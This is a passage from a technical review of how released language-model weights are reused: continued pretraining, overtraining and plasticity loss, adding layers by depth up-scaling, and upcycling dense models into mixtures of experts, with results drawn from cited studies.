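More recent experiments show why high learning rates do damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters on conversational data at different rates. At the same training loss, the models trained at higher rates scored lower on general tests. Doubling the step size roughly doubled how far a model's internal representations rotated away from the base model's, but less than doubled the improvement in loss, so reaching a given loss in large steps rotates them further. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found the same link between high rates and forgetting in 6-million-parameter models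 that moved from English to Spanish. With replay, those models could train at a high rate and reach the target loss much faster without the extra forgetting. Replay can therefore save compute even though part of the training budget goes to old data.

Developers seldom publish the optimizer state, a running record of recent adjustments that the software keeps during training, so outsiders usually have to continue training without it. Parmar and colleagues compared continued training with and without the optimizer state and found a negligible difference in accuracy.

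### Where the gains come from

Parmar and colleagues trained the model on 300 billion extra tokens in each test and averaged its scores on MMLU, a common-sense test, a programming test and school mathematics in Spanish, Japanese and Thai. The base model averaged 48.9, and continuing on the original mixture raised this to 51.5. The team then added 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers, which made up 10% of the mixture. Using this mixture throughout gave 53.4, but saving it for the last 50 billion tokens gave 54.3. Better-chosen text in both phases and the new learning-rate schedule raised the average to 55.7. The full recipe, which also specifies when to switch mixtures, improved average accuracy over continuing on the original data by a relative 9%, or four to five points.

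In the two-phase test, question-and-answer text made up about 5 billion of the 300 billion tokens and added 2.8 points, slightly more than the 2.6 points from the rest of the run, which continued on the original mixture. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the format of the tests, as with the instruction data in Biderman and colleagues' programming experiment. The result is therefore good evidence that a small amount of well-chosen text late in a run helps, but weaker evidence that hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text help.

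### Runs of a trillion tokens or more

Parmar and colleagues say their recipe works for runs of 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens. NVIDIA also continued training Nemotron-4-340B on 1 trillion tokens, using a new data mixture and a small share of question-and-answer text. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that Ibrahim and colleagues cite as a user of their techniques, continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay.

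| Model | Whose weights | Tokens added | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B | NVIDIA's own | 1 trillion, after 8 trillion | 81.1 on MMLU at the end |
| DeepSeek-V2, continued | DeepSeek's own | 6 trillion | Much better at code, most natural-language ability kept |
| Colosseum 355B | Another developer's, probably NVIDIA's | 2 to 2.5 trillion, after 8 or 9 trillion | 82.04 on MMLU at the end |

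Only Domyn's run measures the value of a release, because the other two labs could have done the same work without publishing anything. DeepSeek also started from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had decayed, which made the transition smoother. Outsiders can rarely do this because most developers release only the final checkpoint, saved after the decay.

If Domyn's base was Nemotron, 2 trillion tokens of further training and about 4% more parameters raised the MMLU score by less than one point, from 81.1 to 82.04. A scaling law would predict roughly that small a gain, because the run added only about 23% to the compute already used, which lowers loss by about 1% with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05. The score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose from 94.28 to 94.81, but NVIDIA tested its model without worked examples and iGenius gave five, which could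 explain the difference.

MMLU covers little of what Domyn wanted from the run, so the small gain doesn't mean the compute was mostly wasted. The run also quadrupled the length of text the model could process and added financial material, whose effect Domyn didn't report separately. Almost all of Colosseum's general ability came from the model Domyn downloaded. A 355-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would have seen fewer than 6 tokens per parameter, far below Chinchilla's 20, and would very probably have scored much lower.

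DeepSeek's result was different because its new text shifted heavily towards code. This left the model a lot to learn, and it improved greatly at code while losing some of its natural-language ability. When the mixture stays close to the original, gains flatten quickly and the model loses little of its existing ability.

### Are heavily trained models harder to adapt?

Researchers argue in several studies that long pretraining makes a model a worse starting point for further training. If so, the newest releases, which were trained on the most text, could be less useful to those who continue training them than their scores suggest. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested this on OLMo-1B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction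 tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on general tests than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and was no better than the one trained on 1.5 trillion.

Springer and colleagues explain this by arguing that parameters become more fragile as pretraining goes on. They trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise raised loss on general web text more in models that had trained longer. Early in training, the base model improves faster than its fragility grows, so more pretraining still helps the modified model. Past a certain point, fragility grows faster and the modified model gets worse. Rofin and colleagues attribute much of this to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining, which leaves the model where small changes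 to the weights raise the loss steeply. Springer and colleagues had lowered the rate to zero in all their small models, so differences in the final rate can't fully explain the effect, although longer runs also spend more steps at low rates.

Springer and colleagues tested fine-tuning on fairly small datasets, not continued training for hundreds of billions of tokens. Research on loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn new material, comes closer to that. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they copied the model and measured how fast the copy learned Vietnamese. Training on the other languages usually helped at first, but eventually every model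 learned Vietnamese more slowly. The decline started after the first cycle for the smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. Larger models declined later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. The changes were small. At its best, the largest model's score on the Vietnamese measure was only a little over 1.5% better than after its first cycle.

Tokens per parameter give a rough way to compare these results with real releases. Overtraining began to harm OLMo-1B at about 2,500 tokens per parameter and the 83-million-parameter model at about 3,400. Springer and colleagues saw no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. NVIDIA's 15-billion-parameter model had seen roughly 500 and Nemotron-4-340B only 26, so their successful runs are weak evidence about overtraining. Qwen3-8B, at 4,500, is a better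 test. The Swallow team still raised its scores on Japanese knowledge and translation with 200 billion more tokens, so overtraining didn't stop the model from learning. The run may have been less efficient than one starting from a less-trained Qwen3-8B, but nobody has compared the two.

The penalty also depends on how the actor switches to new data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) ran an OLMo-style experiment with replay or a gradual transition from web text to instruction data. Both reduced the damage, and with the gradual transition, the most heavily trained checkpoint got the best result on one instruction dataset. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes changes to the original pretraining that make a model easier to adapt later, but only the original developer can make them.

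A base model that has lost some plasticity can still be a better starting point than random weights. *FIRE* (2026) continued training a 100-million-parameter model from increasingly pretrained checkpoints and compared each with a model reset to random weights. The advantage of continuing shrank as the first stage got longer, but the reset model never overtook the continued one. The model was very small, but the result agrees with Liew and Kato's finding that the gain from a better-trained base narrows over the second stage. Overtraining therefore seems to make the head start smaller than the inherited compute suggests, especially for small models, without eliminating it.

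### When only the post-trained version is available

Outsiders can continue pretraining a model even if its developer has published only the post-trained version, as the Swallow team did with GPT-OSS. This takes more care than starting from a base model, because the actor also has to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. Raw text contains few examples of a helpful assistant answering questions, so long training on it tends to weaken that ability. Refusals and other safety behaviour are presumably vulnerable in the same way.

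Domyn faced this problem when it turned Colosseum into a newer model, Domyn-Large. It started from the instruction-tuned version, and it warns that further training can erode such a model's instruction-following unless the data and training settings are carefully controlled. Domyn cut the model to about 260 billion parameters, then trained it on only about 50 billion tokens, at a peak learning rate a tenth of the one used for Colosseum. The corpus combined web text, code and scientific articles with instruction-style examples and mathematics problems, which act as a kind of replay for post-trained abilities. Domyn then repeated instruction tuning with 2.5 million examples, including some for safety.

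Continued pretraining extended the model's context length in steps from about 16,000 tokens to 64,000 and lowered its loss on specialist and multilingual text. On a synthetic test of long documents, Domyn-Large did far better than Colosseum at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The main instruction-following scores were measured after the second round of instruction tuning, so they don't show how much of that ability the training on raw text had eroded. Domyn was also continuing its own model and had its own instruction data, whereas an outsider has to find or generate a substitute for both that data and the original pretraining text.

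Publishing only post-trained weights means that instruction tuning has to be repaired after further pretraining. It also encourages cautious learning rates, which limit how much the model learns from each new token. The released weights still contain the pretraining knowledge that makes up most of the head start. An actor with enough compute for a 400-billion-token run can usually redo instruction tuning as well, since that takes far fewer tokens.

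## Enlarging a released model by adding layers

The size of a small released model eventually limits how much it can gain from continued pretraining. Longpre and colleagues' scaling law for English gives a rough estimate of the effect, though it covers only training from scratch. By that law, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 34 trillion more to match an 11.5-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion. Some groups therefore enlarge a released model first, usually by depth up-scaling, in which they build extra layers from the existing ones and then continue pretraining.

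### How SOLAR joins two copies

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, described a simple version of the method, which they used at the South Korean company Upstage. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, computes a correction, adds it to the list and passes the result on. All layers read and write lists of the same length, so a developer can repeat or remove layers without changing the rest of the model. The method has four steps:

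1. Take a model with n layers and copy it.
2. Delete the last m layers of the original and the first m layers of the copy.
3. Stack the copy on top of the original, which gives s = 2(n − m) layers.
4. Continue pretraining the enlarged model.

With n = 32 and m = 8, the new model has 48 layers. They are layers 1 to 24 of the original, followed by layers 9 to 32 of the copy.

The joined model at first performs worse than the original. At the seam, layer 9 receives the output of layer 24, although it was trained on the output of layer 8. Kim and colleagues measure the mismatch by how far apart neighbouring layers were in the original model, which is 1 everywhere except at the seam. Stacking two complete copies would connect layer 32 to layer 1, a distance of 31. Deleting eight layers on each side of the seam reduces the distance to 15. They argue that continued pretraining can repair a smaller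 mismatch more quickly, and they report that performance recovered fast. However, they tried only m = 8, which they chose mainly because of hardware limits, so they have not shown that the smaller distance caused the recovery.

*LESA* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured the initial damage on other models. Joining two copies of Llama 3 8B in this way raised its perplexity from 5.20 to 7.81 before any further training. Doing the same with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B raised perplexity from 3.78 to infinity, so the method doesn't always produce a usable starting point.

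Upstage built SOLAR 10.7B from the Llama 2 architecture, initialized with the weights of Mistral 7B, a stronger model with a compatible design. Kim and colleagues did not report how many further tokens they trained on or what text they used, so outsiders can't calculate the added compute or the head start from Mistral's weights. SOLAR 10.7B averaged 66.0 on six tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B. More than half of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the score rose from 37.8 to 55.5. The score on the MMLU exam rose by only 1.3 points. The new training text may therefore explain as much of the gain as the new layers, and Upstage published no results for Mistral 7B trained further on the same text without added layers.

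### Adding layers without a seam

Researchers at Tencent and three universities avoided the initial damage in *LLaMA Pro* (2024). They divided the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B into eight groups of four and inserted a copy of each group's last layer after the group, which gave 40 layers and 8.3 billion parameters. In each new layer, they set to zero the two matrices that produce what the layer adds to its input, so the enlarged model initially behaved exactly like Llama 2. They then froze the original layers and trained only the new ones, about 1 billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens of Python code and mathematics. This took about a week on 16 Nvidia H800 chips.

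The enlarged model solved 28.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 13.1% for Llama 2 7B, and its MMLU score rose slightly, from 46.9 to 47.9. Code Llama 7B, which Meta made by training all of Llama 2's weights on 500 billion tokens, solved 33.5% of the programming problems but scored only 31.1 on MMLU. Freezing the original layers helped preserve general knowledge, but the comparison doesn't show that the extra layers were necessary, because the two models trained on different data and replay can limit forgetting without enlarging the model.

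Yang and colleagues' method, LESA, predicts each new layer from its neighbours. It breaks the weights of all the layers into shared components, then trains a small neural network to predict a layer's mixture of those components from the layers directly below and above it. Llama 3 8B provides only 30 training examples (layers 1 to 3, layers 2 to 4 and so on). The trained network generates new layers to insert between adjacent layers in the upper half of the model. The method is based on the observation that weights change gradually from layer to layer, but Yang and colleagues could see this pattern in only one of the seven kinds of weight matrix.

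In *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025) instead build each new layer by merging two neighbouring layers. Neurons in the same position in two layers may have different functions, so averaging the layers position by position can mix unrelated neurons. Cao and colleagues therefore match neurons with similar weights before averaging them, using optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. They then set the new layers' output matrices to zero, as in LLaMA Pro, and train only those layers.

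### Head-to-head tests on Llama 3

Yang and colleagues enlarged Llama 3 8B to 48 layers and 11.5 billion parameters with three of the methods and trained each model on Wikipedia text for 6,000 steps. Cao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with 1.5 billion tokens of educational web text, and added their own method and a same-size control. The two groups averaged different tests, so scores can't be compared across columns.

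| Method | Yang and colleagues, 3,000 steps | Yang and colleagues, 6,000 steps | Cao and colleagues, full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR's method | 45.3 | 47.9 | 64.2 |
| LLaMA Pro | 60.9 | 62.7 | 68.5 |
| LESA | 64.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 |
| Optimal transport | Not tested | Not tested | 68.8 |
| Same-size base, trained further | Not tested | Not tested | 66.3 |

SOLAR's method did very badly in Yang and colleagues' test. After 6,000 training steps, the model scored between 29 and 32 on a Chinese exam and two reading tests, not far above the 25 that guessing would give. Its perplexity was 9.8 after 3,000 steps and 8.1 after 6,000. If Yang and colleagues measured perplexity on the same text before training, when it was 7.81, the model was still worse than when it started.

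That result is weak evidence of how the method performs in a long run. Both groups followed the original designs, so they updated every weight of the SOLAR-style model but only the new layers of the others. The SOLAR-style model thus had to recover from its damaged seam on very little text while its inherited layers were also changing. When Yang and colleagues unfroze LESA's original layers, its loss also fluctuated and fell much more slowly. The test therefore compares training procedures as well as ways of building layers. SOLAR's method also came last in Cao and colleagues' test, but by a much smaller margin.

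How the new layers are filled seems to matter less than the papers' titles suggest. When Cao and colleagues copied the neighbouring layer and set the copy's outputs to zero, the model scored 68.82, compared with 68.84 for optimal transport. New layers with random weights and zeroed outputs scored 68.43. Most of the advantage over SOLAR's method probably comes from starting with new layers that change nothing and protecting the inherited ones.

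Freezing layers also saves time, especially when the new layers are near the top, because training has to work backwards only as far as the lowest layer it updates. Cao and colleagues needed 12.9 hours with the new layers in the top half and 14.9 hours with them in the bottom half, while SOLAR's method took 22.9 hours. LESA trained as fast as optimal transport, but took almost five hours to build its new layers, compared with 37 minutes for optimal transport.

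### Who has enlarged released models

The Polish Bielik models, made by the open-science project SpeakLeash with the computing centre Cyfronet, are the best-documented case. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes enlarging Mistral 7B v0.2 to 50 layers and about 11 billion parameters, using SOLAR's method with m = 7. The developers chose that size because the model still runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Their corpus contained 198 billion tokens, of which 90 billion were Polish and most of the rest English, for replay. They trained on it twice, for a total of about 400 billion tokens and 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

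Ociepa and colleagues report that Bielik 11B v2 outperformed many models with two to six times as many parameters, mostly on Polish tests. That shows the project succeeded, but not how much the extra layers contributed. The team had earlier trained Mistral 7B v0.1 further on Polish without enlarging it (*Bielik 7B v0.1*, 2024), but comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of size because they also differ in base model and data. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports improvements on most benchmarks, but the contribution of the extra layers is again unclear because the team had also enlarged the corpus fivefold, to more than 1.1 trillion tokens in 32 languages.

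*Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers enlarged Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter release. They tried averaging layers, combining them in other ways and duplicating them. Duplicating layers in the middle of the model gave the lowest starting loss, but the enlarged model still did worse than the original until they trained it on 100 billion tokens. Mistral had not released its training data, so they used an open corpus instead of replaying the original data. The developers valued the method partly because it let them choose a model's size and speed without pretraining a new one.

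A much smaller project came closer to isolating the effect of size. In *XMainframe*, Dau, Dao and colleagues (2024) at the Vietnamese company FPT Software set out to build a model that understood COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still use. They trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B further at its original size and in a version enlarged from 30 to 48 layers, on a corpus of 236 million tokens about COBOL and mainframe computers, mixed with general instruction data. After instruction tuning, the larger model answered 77.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68.6% for the smaller one. For summarising COBOL code, the larger model scored 62.6 and the smaller one 22.2 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference answers. Their scores for answering open questions were almost the same, at 20.9 and 20.4.

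Dau and colleagues do not explain why the gain is so uneven. Training the larger model also takes about 50% more compute for the same text, and the test questions came from the same pipeline as the instruction data. The result suggests that extra layers can help a model learn narrow material, but it is weak evidence about general ability or long training runs.

### Does enlarging beat continuing at the same size?

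A fair test would continue training the released model at its original size and in an enlarged version, drawing on the same text and giving both the same compute. If the group updates every weight, the 11.5-billion-parameter version needs about 44% more compute per token than the 8-billion-parameter one, so the smaller model should get 44% more tokens. The test would also have to account for use after training, because a model with 50% more layers remains slower and more expensive to run.

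Cao and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this standard. They gave both versions the same number of tokens, not the same compute, but freezing most of the enlarged model narrowed the difference in compute. They published no training time for the same-size base. SOLAR's method needed 22.9 hours for 48 layers, which suggests that training all layers of a 32-layer model would have taken about 15 hours, slightly longer than the optimal-transport model took. The enlarged model's 2.6-point lead is therefore not simply the result of extra compute.

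The enlarged model's advantage may, however, come from forgetting less, not from having more capacity. Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 7.33 before training. After training, the same-size model's perplexity was 8.35 and the optimal-transport model's was 7.73. If Cao and colleagues used the same text for all three figures, both models got worse at predicting it, and the enlarged one got worse by less. The same-size model was a weak baseline because it had neither frozen layers nor replay. When Cao and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, the optimal-transport model led by 0.9 points, LLaMA Pro and LESA led by only 0.2, and SOLAR's method again fell behind the unenlarged model.

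The run also used only 1.5 billion tokens, less than 1% as many as Bielik's, and new layers that start out doing nothing may need far more text before they add much. A longer run could therefore favour enlargement, but it could equally favour the same-size model if replay protected its old abilities. None of the groups described here has trained both versions on tens or hundreds of billions of tokens with matched compute.

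*Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) shows how to match compute across methods by giving each the same total number of operations, so models that started with fewer layers processed more tokens. But it added layers during a model's initial pretraining, so its experiments don't measure the benefit of enlarging a released model.

The case for enlargement is stronger when the alternative is training a larger model from scratch. *μpscaling small models* (2026) tested widening, which makes each layer larger instead of adding layers. A widened GPT-2 model needed 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of further training to match the best loss of an equally wide model trained from scratch. Training the small base had taken 1.06 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the paper reports that the two together still took less compute than the from-scratch run. If so, starting from the small model saved more compute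 than it had taken to train, which can happen because early training takes less compute on a small model. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and widening a model is not the same as adding layers, but the result still weakens the argument that an actor has to abandon released weights once it has the resources to train a larger model, because it may be able to enlarge them instead.

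## Turning a released dense model into a mixture of experts

Adding layers makes a released model larger, but every token must pass through the new layers, so training and running the model take proportionally more compute. A mixture of experts avoids much of that increase because it uses only part of its parameters for each token. Upcycling builds such a model from the weights of a dense one. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Google and compared it with adding layers. The researchers enlarged T5 Base, a Google language model, in both ways and chose the number of extra layers so that the two enlarged models ran at about the same speed. Both soon improved on the original, but the mixture of experts did better.

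### How upcycling works

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Upcycling changes only the feed-forward blocks:

1. Copy the attention weights and everything else outside the feed-forward blocks unchanged.
2. Replace each feed-forward block with several experts, often eight, each an exact copy of it. Komatsuzaki and colleagues replaced only half the blocks, with 32 experts each, while later studies usually replace them all.
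3. Put a router with random weights in front of the experts. For each token, it scores the experts and picks the best few, often two.
4. Continue pretraining, usually with a small penalty added to the loss when the router sends most tokens to the same experts.

The new model has many more parameters but needs only moderately more compute. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) uses a design in which feed-forward blocks hold 12 of every 16 parameters. With eight experts, a 1-billion-parameter model grows to about 6.8 billion parameters. If the router picks two experts per token, about 1.9 billion are active, so each token takes 1.75 times the original compute. SOLAR's method instead adds 50% more layers, which increases both compute and parameters by only about 50%. The saving is smaller in practice than in arithmetic operations, because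 the machines must hold all the experts in memory and exchange data with one another.

The enlarged model starts at the same loss as the dense one. An expert layer's output is a weighted sum over the experts that the router picked:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x), with g₁ + g₂ = 1

Here x is the layer's input for one token, E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts, and g₁ and g₂ are their weights. Just after copying, both experts compute the same function as the old block F, so y = (g₁ + g₂)F(x) = F(x). The router is random at this point, but the output is the same whichever experts it chooses.

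This holds only if the routing weights of the chosen experts add up to one. Some designs divide the routing weight among all eight experts before picking two, which leaves the output at about a quarter of its proper size. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) reports that this second design trained better at NVIDIA once the experts' own weights were scaled up to correct the output size. The scaling improved the loss by 1.5%.

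### Why identical experts are slow to specialise

Starting with identical experts preserves the loss but makes early training inefficient. While the experts are identical, the router's choice doesn't affect the output, so the prediction loss doesn't train the router to send code to one expert and Japanese to another. The experts become different only because each happens to process different tokens. Until they do, the model has many more parameters than the original dense model but can compute little that the original couldn't.

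Liew and colleagues add that the block from a well-trained parent is already close to the best weights for a dense model, so each copy has little to gain by moving away. The learning rate matters for the same reason. When He and colleagues upcycled a 2-billion-parameter model and continued training it on 110 billion tokens at the low rate where the dense run had ended, the experts stayed almost identical to the original block and the loss soon stopped improving. Raising the rate back to its earlier peak made the loss worse at first but eventually lower, and the experts moved much further from the original. The high rate caused no serious forgetting, but this was an easy test because the model had already seen the training text.

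Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, examined which experts their models used for Japanese, English and code. In a model upcycled by plain copying from a 1.5-billion-parameter parent, the router always chose the same two experts, and most of the others did little or nothing. Applying the balancing penalty to each layer separately spread the tokens more evenly but didn't noticeably improve the loss or the test scores. Using all the experts therefore isn't enough to improve performance if they remain too similar.

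### What upcycling gains over the dense model

Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that upcycling worked best when the extra training used between 10% and 60% of the compute spent on the dense parent. The upcycled T5 Large and T5 Base scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than their dense counterparts on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after 46% and 55% extra training. The upcycled models also beat mixtures of experts trained from scratch with the parent's full compute budget. T5 learned to fill gaps in text, while current models learn to predict the next token, so these results don't transfer directly to them.

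He et al. ran the comparison on a model closer to current ones, a 15-billion-parameter NVIDIA model already trained on 8 trillion tokens. They trained one copy as a dense model on 1 trillion more tokens, and upcycled another copy and trained it on the same text. The dense model scored 65.3% on the MMLU exam and the upcycled one 67.6%. No comparable test exists for depth up-scaling, so the evidence that enlargement helps in a long run is stronger for upcycling. However, the two models trained on the same number of tokens, and if each token used two full-size experts, the upcycled model used about 1.7 times as much compute.

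### The scaling law and its crossover

A dense continuation is only one alternative. An actor with enough compute could train the same mixture of experts from random weights, which lets the experts differ from the beginning. Liew and colleagues, who work at the Japanese company SB Intuitions, measured when that becomes the better choice. They trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, upcycled them at different stages and fitted the formula that Liew and Kato later reused for dense models:

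L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense parent, and D₂ is the number used after upcycling. As in the later version, a longer-trained parent lowers the starting loss but slows the gains from the second stage. For a model with eight experts, two of them active, adding the term α₃ log D₁, which describes this slowdown, cut the fit's error from 0.0095 to 0.0031.

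The slowdown is small. In a version of the law that also covers model size, α₁ is 0.043, α₂ is 0.085 and α₃ is about 0.0008. Each doubling of D₂ removes about 4.6% of the loss that training can still reduce in this part of the formula after a parent run of 4 billion tokens, and about 4.2% after a run of 2 trillion. With these constants, the parent's extra training would hurt only if D₂ exceeded 10²³ tokens, far more text than exists. If the law holds that far, a longer-trained parent is therefore better for any run an actor could carry out.

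For the crossover, Liew and colleagues asked at what number of tokens, D*, a model trained from scratch matches an upcycled one:

D* ≈ 4 × (N/10⁹)^(−0.7 + 0.04 log(N/10⁹)) billion tokens

N is the size of the dense parent. When N is 1 billion parameters, the bracket equals one and D* is 4 billion tokens. When N is 7 billion, the exponent is about −0.62 with natural logarithms, and D* is about 1.2 billion tokens (1.1 billion with base-10 logarithms). These budgets are small. A 7-billion-parameter model in the Swallow project received about 80 times as much text as the formula gives for that size.

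To get a single number from the formula, Liew and colleagues set D₁ and D₂ equal, an assumption that no released model satisfies. The 4-billion-token crossover therefore applies to a parent trained on only 4 billion tokens, or 4 tokens per parameter. That is a fifth of Chinchilla's ratio and less than a hundredth of what recent small releases receive. Upcycling helps so little at the crossover because the parent is barely trained.

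Putting a realistic parent into the same law gives a different answer. For a 1-billion-parameter parent trained on 2 trillion tokens, the published constants predict these losses:

| Tokens after the start | Upcycled model | Same model from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2.22 | 2.42 |
| 100 billion | 2.00 | 2.05 |

The upcycled model is still predicted to be ahead at 25 times the supposed crossover budget. At larger budgets, the predicted gap is so small that rounding in the published constants could change its sign. The calculation also extrapolates the law well beyond its data, since the 1-billion-parameter parent in the experiments was trained on at most about 74 billion tokens.

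This explains why labs upcycle for hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens despite the formula. The compute for their dense parents' long training is already spent. Liew and colleagues conclude that upcycling makes little sense for a group that would first have to train the dense model, since the same compute gives a better result in a single run from scratch. That conclusion doesn't apply to a group that downloads the parent.

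### Direct comparisons with training from scratch

The clearest evidence against upcycling for long training runs comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its data and training code along with its weights. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) took the institute's OLMo-1B, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens, converted it into a mixture of eight experts with two active, and trained it on 610 billion more. They also trained an identical mixture of experts from scratch on 610 billion tokens. The from-scratch model caught up after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead by about 600 billion. The team planned to train its own model on 5 trillion tokens, so it started from scratch.

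Muennighoff and colleagues give two reasons why the inherited weights helped so briefly. OLMo-1B had about 1,500 training tokens per parameter, so its weights may have settled too firmly into values that suit a dense model. The upcycled model also inherited design choices the team had come to regret. A group can add some newer components after upcycling but can't change how the original developer initialised the model. Any group that continues training someone else's weights has this problem, and it grows as the release ages.

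In *Skywork-MoE*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Kunlun ran a smaller test. They saved a 0.3-billion-parameter dense model after 100 billion and 300 billion tokens, upcycled both versions and compared them with a mixture of experts trained from scratch. After 100 billion tokens of mixture-of-experts training, the from-scratch model roughly matched the model upcycled from the earlier version. It also beat the model upcycled from the later version, though that model's constant low learning rate probably hurt its performance. After 300 billion tokens, the from-scratch model beat every upcycled one. They recommend upcycling when the new training budget is much smaller than the compute already spent on the dense model, and training from scratch when the budget is at least twice that compute.

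| Test | Dense parent | When the from-scratch model caught up | Share of the parent's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsuzaki and colleagues | T5 Base | Late in the run | About 120% of its compute |
| Wei and colleagues | 0.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | About 100 billion tokens | About 100% of its tokens |
| Liew and colleagues, formula | 1 billion parameters, 4 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 100% of its tokens, by assumption |
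| Muennighoff and colleagues | OLMo-1B, 2 trillion tokens | About 500 billion tokens | 25% of its tokens |
| Nakamura and colleagues, plain copying | 1.5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Not within 500 billion tokens, by test scores | More than 50% of its tokens |

The shares are closer than they look, partly because they count different things. A token takes about 1.75 times as much compute in a model with two active experts as in its parent, so OLMoE's 25% of tokens is about 44% of the parent's compute. Researchers also disagree about what the 120% means. Komatsuzaki and colleagues plot the upcycled and from-scratch models against the training time added after the dense run, which suggests that both had used 120% when their performance matched. Muennighoff and colleagues, like Liew and colleagues, take it to mean that a from-scratch model with 120% matched an upcycled one with only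 20%, which would make the upcycled model's head start much larger.

The rest of the spread has several plausible causes, and no experiment separates them. T5 has a different design and objective, and its upcycled version selects tokens for each expert, while most current models select experts for each token. Nakamura and colleagues compared test scores, while Wei and colleagues and Liew and colleagues compared loss. The parent's training probably matters most. Of the parents with known token counts, OLMo-1B had the most tokens per parameter, and its upcycled version lost its lead over a model trained from scratch after the least further training relative to the parent's token count. Against this, Komatsuzaki and colleagues upcycled an image model at different stages of its training and found about the same gain each time, but they measured the gain against continued dense training, not against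 a model trained from scratch.

The share is also the wrong measure for someone who downloads the parent for free. The converted model's lead over one trained from scratch lasted about 4 billion tokens in Liew and colleagues' formula, 100 billion in Wei and colleagues' test and 500 billion in OLMoE's, so it lasted longer with parents that had trained on more text. The 500 billion figure exceeds the crossovers that ATLAS measured for models continued at their original size, but a well-funded lab could still train past it.

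### Making the experts differ

If similar experts are the problem, the simplest remedy is to add random noise to each copy so that they start out different, but the evidence for this is mixed. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a little noise did almost nothing and a lot did damage. Muennighoff and colleagues saw no benefit.

Drop-Upcycling, proposed by Nakamura and colleagues, discards part of each expert's copy of the parent's feed-forward block. The block consists of many small units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. For every expert, the method picks half the units at random and replaces all their weights with random numbers that have the same average and spread as the old ones. Each expert keeps half of the parent's units, and any two experts share only about a quarter of them. The enlarged model no longer starts at exactly the parent's loss, but its experts can specialise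 from the first step.

The researchers trained dense parents on 1 trillion tokens and the mixtures of experts on 500 billion, then averaged scores on 12 Japanese and English tests. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter parent:

| Starting point | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dense parent, not upcycled | 32.5 |
| Mixture of experts from scratch | 34.5 |
| Plain copying | 37.4 |
| Copies trained separately on Japanese, English and code, then combined | 38.6 |
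| New random weights in all feed-forward blocks | 38.9 |
| Copying with random noise | 39.1 |
| Drop-Upcycling | 40.3 |

The model that kept none of the parent's feed-forward weights still beat plain copying. It also led the from-scratch model by 4.4 points, about three-quarters of Drop-Upcycling's lead. Most of the advantage over training from scratch in this test therefore came from the inherited attention weights and embeddings, and the copied experts partly hurt performance.

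With a 3.7-billion-parameter parent, the Drop-Upcycling model scored 44.4, while the from-scratch model scored 40.1 and never overtook it during the 500 billion tokens. A dense 3.7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.1 trillion tokens reached only 41.1. A dense 13-billion-parameter model scored 44.5, and Nakamura and colleagues point out that the upcycled model used about a quarter of its training compute, a figure that leaves out the parent. The upcycled run took 2.0 × 10²² FLOP and the parent's training took 2.7 × 10²², together 63% of the 13-billion-parameter model's compute. The saving is therefore modest for a group that trains both models, and only a group that downloads the parent gets all of it.

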